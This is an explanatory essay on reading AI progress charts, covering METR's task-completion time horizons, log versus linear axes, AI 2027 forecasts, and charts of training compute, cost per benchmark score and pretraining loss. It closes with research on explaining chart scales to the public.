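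Each AI model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A stronger model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of the length divides the odds by the same factor. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, t = 2^(α/β). For GPT-4 it is about four minutes.

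Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the points into a straight line. In its original March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one.

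### How the chart looks on each axis

The original chart has a log axis. Poleg's version, in *The Task Horizon*, also has one but shows only a line tracking the record so far. The chart looks very different on a linear axis. The table uses METR's estimates for five leading models. The o3 figure comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figure from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

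| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Height on a linear axis (0 to 12 hours) | Height on a log axis (1 minute to 12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1% | 21% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 13% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 19% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 40% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

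On the linear axis, the last model accounts for 60 per cent of the height, and the two years of progress from GPT-4 to o3 account for 12 per cent. On the log axis, those two years account for almost half.

The axis also affects how uncertain the latest point looks. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a linear axis, the error bar would extend eight times as far above the point as below it, compared with about twice as far on a log axis. A linear chart cut off at 12 hours would hide the upper part of the bar entirely.

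On the log version, Claude Opus 4.5 lies about two-thirds of the way from 1 hour to 10 hours. Many of the Vilnius students read their Covid-19 chart as if values were evenly spaced between the labels. Inferring from that result, someone who made the same mistake here would give the model a horizon of about seven hours.

### Small gains in success, large gains in hours

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of axis. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* argues that a model's overall success rate is enough to predict its time horizon. METR's data for three successive models show how different the same progress looks when measured by success rate and by time horizon.

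| Model | Overall success on METR's tasks | 50% time horizon | Horizon compared with o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 66% | 1 hour 32 minutes | 1 |
| GPT-5 | About 70% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 75% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 3.1 |

A gain of nine percentage points in score becomes a threefold increase in time horizon because METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of its horizon would add a thirteenth of the tasks, or between seven and eight points, to its score. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, each doubling added about 5.5 points, probably because the suite has relatively few long tasks.

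If new models' success rates rose by 5.5 percentage points every four months, a chart of those rates would show a straight line until they approached 100 per cent, while a chart of time horizons would show a doubling every four months.

Hours have an advantage over percentages. If METR added 100 very easy tasks to its suite, every recent model's success rate would rise, but the horizons would barely change. According to a reply to the LessWrong post, many other curves also fit the results and produce an exponential trend, so the growth in hours is not just a product of the S-shaped curve. Still, a headline about a tripling would probably impress most readers more than one about a rise from 66 to 75 per cent, although nobody seems to have tested this.

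### What the hours mean

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR about the measure's limits and how people misinterpret it. Grace Huckins covered the same problem in MIT Technology Review in February. In her article, according to the journalist Derek Thompson, METR's Sydney Von Arx said that people were "reading too much into the graph".

The hours on the chart measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an AI model can work on its own for 12 hours. AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with that horizon might finish a 12-hour task in a few hours or less. A model that runs for a long time also does not necessarily have a long horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because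 many people could divide the problems among themselves. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems.

Another misreading is that the chart's time horizons apply to all work. Soon after the chart appeared, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had presented a result about software as one about tasks in general, which METR's paper had not done. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of three to eight minutes in this kind of computer use. Kwa also mentions a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee in the real world.

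Even within software, the tasks are simpler than the work in most jobs. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR scores its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8.

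A third misreading concerns reliability. A 50 per cent chance of success is too low for many purposes, and Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure also does not mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely delegate the tasks in the first group, but the horizon alone does not show which ones they are.

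### The 50 and 80 per cent lines

METR also publishes an 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed four times out of five. For GPT-5 this was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon is 5.5 times as long, a difference of about two and a half doublings.

METR finds very similar trends at the 50 and 80 per cent levels, so on a log axis the lines are roughly parallel. At a doubling time of four months, the 80 per cent line reaches any given task length about ten months after the 50 per cent line, because the two are about two and a half doublings apart. On a linear axis the same lines move apart. The gap for GPT-5 is less than two hours, but if the ratio stayed the same, it would be almost ten hours for a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent. A reader of the linear chart could conclude that reliability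 was falling further behind, even though the log chart shows a constant delay.

METR calculates both lines from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, α and β, so they are not independent evidence. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80 per cent horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which uses a different statistical model, argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

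Horizons at higher success rates are harder still to estimate. GPT-5's curve implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 per cent were faulty, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

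*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues against measuring time horizons at any fixed level of reliability. People also fail more often at long tasks, so the post compares AI models with human performance at each task length. It concludes that METR's fixed levels probably understate how fast AI is approaching human performance on software tasks. This conclusion depends on good data about human failures, and the post acknowledges that METR needs better human baselines.

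### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

By spring 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The highest points on the chart, which attract the most attention, therefore had the weakest evidence.

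In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. On automatically scored tasks, horizons were still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months instead of the original seven.

AI models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's November article. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and a year later it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," which is apparently a lower standard than being useful.

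The chart may show the fastest-moving part of AI progress. AI companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's original tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without automatic checks to remain hard to establish, so a comparable chart for tasks that require judgment may not be possible soon.

### Equal steps that are not equally hard

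On a log axis, the rise from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to test whether the two rises represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed. Difficulty generally rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

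A small improvement can therefore greatly lengthen the horizon of a model in that range. The rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian's improved estimates for some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted a direct estimate of each model's ability, without using human time, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. So the chart may show growing ability well even where its labels in minutes mislead. But they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than 30 hours. Horizons could rise sharply without a comparable improvement in AI if difficulty again stopped rising with length, or stall while AI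 kept improving if difficulty rose more steeply.

### A firm slope and uncertain levels

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people affects the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November to allow for people's failed attempts and for times that were guessed or based on few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

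If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every point on a log axis moves up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. On a linear axis, the same correction would make the curve 2.3 times as steep everywhere.

Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem because they change the slope of the trend line. For example, using stronger experts for harder tasks could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this. If METR overestimated the longest tasks, so that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was really 6 hours instead of 12, while its estimates for earlier models are right, the average doubling time since GPT-4 would rise only from about 4.6 months to 5.4. The average since o3 would rise from about 3.3 months to 4.9, and much of the recent acceleration would disappear. Kwa is confident about the long-run trend because it covers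 such a wide range of task lengths, but he reports a colleague's warning that inaccurate timings of long tasks could have distorted estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Horizon estimates also depend on the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. Kwa advises ignoring small differences between models. He thought Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so it made little sense to care whether a model was 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

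### The AI 2027 projection

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used METR's measure to project when AI could take over AI research. Its best-known line was superexponential, meaning that the doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With a 5 per cent reduction, that happens after 80 months. On a log axis, the line bends upwards until it is vertical.

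One argument for such a curve is that an AI that could do anything a person can would have no maximum task length. But the data are little help in predicting how fast the doubling time will shrink. Kwa notes that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable curves fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

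The evidence since then has been mixed. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario's line reached four hours at 80 per cent reliability by the end of that year. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, about a tenth of that, and the commenter considered this strong evidence against the superexponential model. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, as training by trial and error took up a larger share of companies' computing budgets.

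Other forecasters came to think their predictions were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50 per cent horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 led her to consider this much too conservative, although she did not take the exact figure literally. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

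In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, moved their forecasts closer again. They all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario expected it to five months later. They base this on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), not on time horizons. Progress could therefore be behind the scenario's schedule on one measure and ahead on another.

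### Clean tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong result. METR had split its tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, and no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks the graph for the messier half should have been the main one, because METR said that messiness captured some of the differences between its tasks and real work. He thinks that graph would have had much less impact.

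Those results cover models released up to March 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. They also concern the level of performance, while METR's main claim is about its growth. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons there differ greatly from those in software. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replies that the tests in those fields share the weaknesses of METR's software tests. He says many rely on guesses about how long tasks take people, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If so, the tests do not independently confirm the trend, even when their results agree.

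Naam makes a similar objection with newer evidence from inside companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do real work for employees. METR's original tasks can no longer measure the best models, so Naam compares this data with horizons he infers from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. The original AI 2027 projection is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. When Naam uses the best model from any company, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

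Independent tests also suggest that benchmark scores overstate performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on Epoch AI's own work. None, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. The second is that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain the ratio of 133, which compares different companies' models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41. The third is that some tasks that employees assign may be impossible.

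Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a model's 80 per cent time horizon. Suppose a model has a success curve like GPT-5's and 15 per cent of its tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80 per cent of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones, which shortens its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 5.5. If 19 per cent are impossible, the horizon shrinks about 40-fold, and if more than 20 per cent are, the model has no 80 per cent horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain most of the gap between benchmark and workplace results, though the real share at the companies may be much smaller.

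Impossible tasks don't explain Naam's evidence on growth as easily, because a fixed share of them would shorten every model's horizon by about the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. He reports that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. But at METR's latest rate, the horizon would double only about once in those four months, so a change in the work that employees assigned could have hidden the doubling.

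## Charts of computing power, cost and training loss

Some charts of AI progress avoid METR's difficulty with timing people because they plot arithmetic operations, dollars or prediction errors, which need no human baseline. But these units are far removed from anything readers might hope for or fear, so readers have to connect them to AI's abilities themselves.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that the image-recognition model AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations in 2012, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25. On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 would be 3 millimetres above the bottom and AlexNet a few millionths of a millimetre. Charts of training compute therefore almost always have a log axis.

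In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold growth, the previous year's value is only 22 per cent of the latest, so the most recent year's increase fills 78 per cent of a linear chart's height. The last two years' increases fill 95 per cent. On a log axis covering 16 years of the same growth, each year's increase fills about 6 per cent.

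A chart of compute doesn't measure ability, and a steep, straight line on one can go with a slow improvement in prediction. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, plotted language models' prediction error against compute and found that the error was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the error by 11 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The podcast CoRecursive uses their plots to explain why buying more chips worked.

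Compute charts also leave out improvements in how well developers use their chips. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used ten fairly easy tests to compare small models trained with methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. The largest of these models used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so the figures may differ for leading models.

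The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early charts of this kind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, starting with the mechanical calculators of around 1900. He used a log axis, extended the curve far into the 21st century, and marked the levels he thought matched an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined.

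Those levels made a chart of hardware look like a forecast of machine intelligence, and they were uncertain. Kurzweil put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, while the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10^14. That hundredfold difference is nearly seven doublings, which moves the crossing date by about seven years if computing power per dollar doubles annually. A computer as fast as a brain would also need suitable software to match its intelligence. Kurzweil argued separately that brain research would provide this software, but the curve did not show that.

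Each point on a chart of computing power depends on a decision to pay for chips and electricity, even if a line that has been straight since 2010 may look inevitable. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending continued to quadruple each year from its present annual rate of almost $40 billion, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in three years, or about 8 per cent of current annual US output, and about a third of that output a year later.

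The physical limits are just as hard to see on the chart. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, typically costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anyone who extrapolates the compute trend is therefore also predicting that investors, chip factories and power companies will keep up, though these limits don't mean that growth is about to stop.

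The people who make these charts distinguish compute from ability. The investment firm BOND plots Epoch AI's data with a note that training compute usually correlates closely with performance but does not measure it directly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a stronger case. It calls the growth of compute the key to AI progress, though it also describes better algorithms and data as crucial. On that view, compute is worth charting because it is a cause of progress that outsiders can estimate.

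### The falling cost of a fixed score

On a cost chart, faster progress makes the line fall more steeply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The table applies this rate to an answer that costs $1 at the start.

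| Year | Cost per answer | Height on a linear axis | Height on a log axis | Answers per dollar | Height of answers per dollar on a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 7.7 cents | 8% | 67% | 13 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.59 cents | 0.6% | 33% | 169 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.046 cents | 0.05% | 0% | 2,197 | 100% |

On a linear axis, 92 per cent of the fall in cost per answer appears in the first year, and progress then seems to be over. Answers per dollar, which contain the same information, stay near zero for two years and then rise steeply. On a log axis, both series are straight lines. Readers might forecast the cost more accurately than the number of answers, since Timmers and Wagenaar found that people judge exponential change better when the numbers fall.

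A falling line may also look reassuring. Padilla and colleagues' Covid-19 experiments suggest that the direction of a line affects perceived risk, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI costs. Cheaper AI helps most users, but it also makes dangerous abilities cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any ability AI has today will soon be very cheap if the trends continue. It also reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are at most a year behind the best models overall. Someone worried about misuse could reasonably find the falling cost line more alarming than a rising line of record scores.

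The rate depends heavily on the score and the test. In an example from Epoch AI's September article, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a 13-fold annual rate would have produced at most a 47-fold fall. One possible reason is that the first model to reach a score is often expensive, so a chart that starts with that model begins at an unusually high price.

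Earlier estimates also varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance might be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the average cost of getting one correct answer, including failed attempts, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another. Over two years, those rates compound to falls of about 600-fold and 10-fold.

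Comparing AI with older technologies also requires choosing where each line starts. A chart by BOND compares the falling cost of AI with that of technologies such as electricity, starting each line at year 0. According to a note, year 0 is the first year with available data, which may be later than the technology's introduction. If an older technology's cost fell fastest before anyone recorded its price, the chart leaves out the period most like AI's present.

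Holding the score fixed makes prices comparable across years, because the newest model is a different product each year. *The Price of Progress* argues that such trends matter for comparing the cost of AI with that of human work and for predicting who will have access to AI. But the price of reaching a fixed score does not show how much people spend. Anthropic's compute bill rose steeply while the cost of any given score fell sharply, because the company was training better models and serving more customers.

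A falling price does not always mean that AI has become cheaper to provide, since a company can cut its profits or sell at a loss. A one-gigawatt data centre with an up-front cost of $38 billion costs only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once it is built, low prices can cover its running costs but might not pay for another data centre.

### What training loss measures

Compute and cost describe what goes into AI, while training loss comes closer to describing a model itself, because it measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss discussed here comes from pretraining, when a model first learns from a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for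 "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the probability was 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 1 per cent, the loss is 4.6. Averaging over all the tokens gives the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of this measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The article calls them perplexity scores, but they must be log-perplexities, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1. The table converts a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 into other units, assuming the scores are averages per token.

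| Unit | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity (loss) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 19% lower |
| Perplexity | 2.69 | 2.23 | 17% lower |
| Typical probability given to the correct token | 37% | 45% | 21% higher |
| Probability of predicting a 1,000-token file exactly | About 10^−430 | About 10^−347 | More than 10^82 times higher |

The typical probability is the geometric mean. All four rows describe the same improvement, which can sound modest or astronomical depending on the unit.

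Switching between linear and log axes makes little difference to a loss chart, because the values span a narrow range. On an axis from 0.80 to 0.99, a loss of 0.895 is 50 per cent of the way up if the axis is linear and 53 per cent if it is logarithmic. Loss is a logarithm, so a linear axis of loss is already a log axis of perplexity. The range of the axis matters much more. The recorded losses, from 0.99 down to 0.80, fill about a fifth of an axis from 0 to 1, and almost all of one from 0.8 to 1.

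No model could predict every arbitrary choice a programmer makes, such as the name of a variable, so a loss of zero is not a sensible target. The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so a reader cannot tell how much improvement is still possible. Pachocki counts this unknown minimum among the measure's problems.

### Why a small drop has no fixed meaning

Loss is an average over many tokens, so it can fall by the same amount for very different reasons. Suppose a 1,000-token program contains ten tokens that require an understanding of what the program does. One model gives each of the ten a probability of 1 in 1,000, and its successor gives each a probability of 1 in 2. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by 0.062. It would fall equally far if the successor gave every token, including brackets and spaces, a probability 6 per cent higher than before. The first improvement might let the model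 write a program it could not write before, while the second might change almost nothing that a user would notice.

A capable model can also have a very high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still do most jobs.

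Stanciuc associates OpenAI's successive drops in loss with new skills, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematics problems. People matched these skills to the losses after the skills had appeared. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pairing skills with losses can still make the vertical axis look like a scale of ability, much as the brains on Kurzweil's chart did.

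*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. A chart of the two models' pretraining loss would have shown a plateau during a period when Epoch AI found that progress was speeding up on three of its four measures of ability.

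### What "seven times faster" compares

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for METR. The record covers 13 models, with loss measured on text from OpenAI code that the models had not trained on. The researchers fitted two straight lines, one up to February 2026 and one after it, and left out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as steep.

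The chart compares two rates of falling loss at one company, so it does not mean that AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast. The ratio is large partly because the first rate was so low. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two lines imply that loss fell by about 0.19 over four years, or 0.047 a year, and the recent rate is a little over three times that average.

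In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user calls METR's main plot "clickbaity" and suggests that the bend reflects a recovery at OpenAI. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the recent slope includes a one-off gain and should become less steep. gw presents this as a hypothesis that others need to rule out.

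The bend could also come partly from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method split the same file into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the file equally well would show a loss per token of 0.97 instead of 0.92. That increase would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the later fall look more exceptional. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

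Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which could lower their loss on code without lowering it similarly on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference to the results for 19 open models. That weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may behave differently.

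Ivanov's main question was how much ability improves when loss stays the same. Ivanov used the loss and release date of reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Loss for these models could therefore have stayed completely flat while scores rose at about half the usual rate.

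The opposite may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, when loss fell much faster but the trend in broad capability indexes showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a December note in which METR's researchers suggest a possible explanation, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens. The researchers describe the note as less thoroughly reviewed than their usual reports.

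Raschka would like the loss chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates along the bottom. If the newest models fell on the old curve, extra compute would explain the improvement, and the next drop in loss would depend on paying for more. If they fell below it, better methods or data would probably be responsible. Readers cannot tell from the published chart which explanation is right.

### A trend that its makers want to limit

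In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training models to predict text, so progress in prediction is central to understanding progress in AI. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He published the record in support of such limits, but a line that suddenly bends downwards could persuade readers that AI progress has escaped anyone's control.

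Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also worked on the 2020 power law, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that, according to Anthropic, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

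Larsen and colleagues support such a limit but prefer other ways of slowing AI. Under a limit, companies could keep discovering more efficient training methods without using them in a new model. Their loss lines would stay flat while the unused improvements built up. If a company abandoned the agreement, its line could drop abruptly.

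## How to design an AI trend chart for the public

A chart of AI progress that makes sense to specialists may mislead newspaper readers. *Measuring Real World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics*, which used a probability sample of more than 3,000 people in the United States, found that education and age affect how well people interpret charts. Designers can explain the axis, describe the growth in words or use another scale. Researchers have tested all three, but on topics other than AI.

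### Explaining a log axis

For Study 3, Ryan and Evers recruited 910 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 739 who passed their attention checks. Some watched a 1-minute-45-second clip from a Vox video explaining log axes, while the others watched a painter describe how to paint a nature scene. All then saw charts of Covid-19 cases in four countries, with either linear or log axes throughout, and rated growth and danger on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points lower the ratings were with log axes.

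| Rating | After the painting video | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Danger | 0.34 | 0.10 |

These figures assume that the conditions were coded as in Study 2, and the gaps after the painting video nearly match those in that study. The explanation therefore seems to have halved the effect on judged growth and removed about two-thirds of the effect on judged danger.

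Average ratings across the two axes hardly changed, so the gap must have narrowed because people with log charts gave higher ratings after the explanatory video and people with linear charts gave slightly lower ones. This makes it harder to argue that the video simply corrected a mistake by log readers.

The video's benefit is also less certain than the axis's effect. As in Study 2, the analysis treated each person's four ratings as independent. In the worst case, the test statistics for the video's effect would fall from 3.3 to 1.6 for growth and from 2.6 to 1.3 for danger, both too low for statistical significance. Even if the video works, few people will watch one before looking at a chart in the news.

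A brief explanation of log graphs may not be enough. At the end of Appendix Study 3, Ryan and Evers showed people linear and log graphs and explained both. Only 43 per cent correctly identified the main feature of a log graph. People also preferred the linear graphs and found them more informative.

### Putting growth into words

Correcting people's idea of growth can change their policy views without any chart. In one experiment from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), conducted in the second half of March 2020, some American participants read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising steadily, when US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates of the past week's cases reflected the acceleration better than the control group's, and they supported social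 distancing more (p = 0.019). But the warning contained alarming news as well as a lesson about growth, and either could have raised support.

Another experiment avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group immediately estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. The other group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. This second group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). So it can help to take readers through the doublings one at a time.

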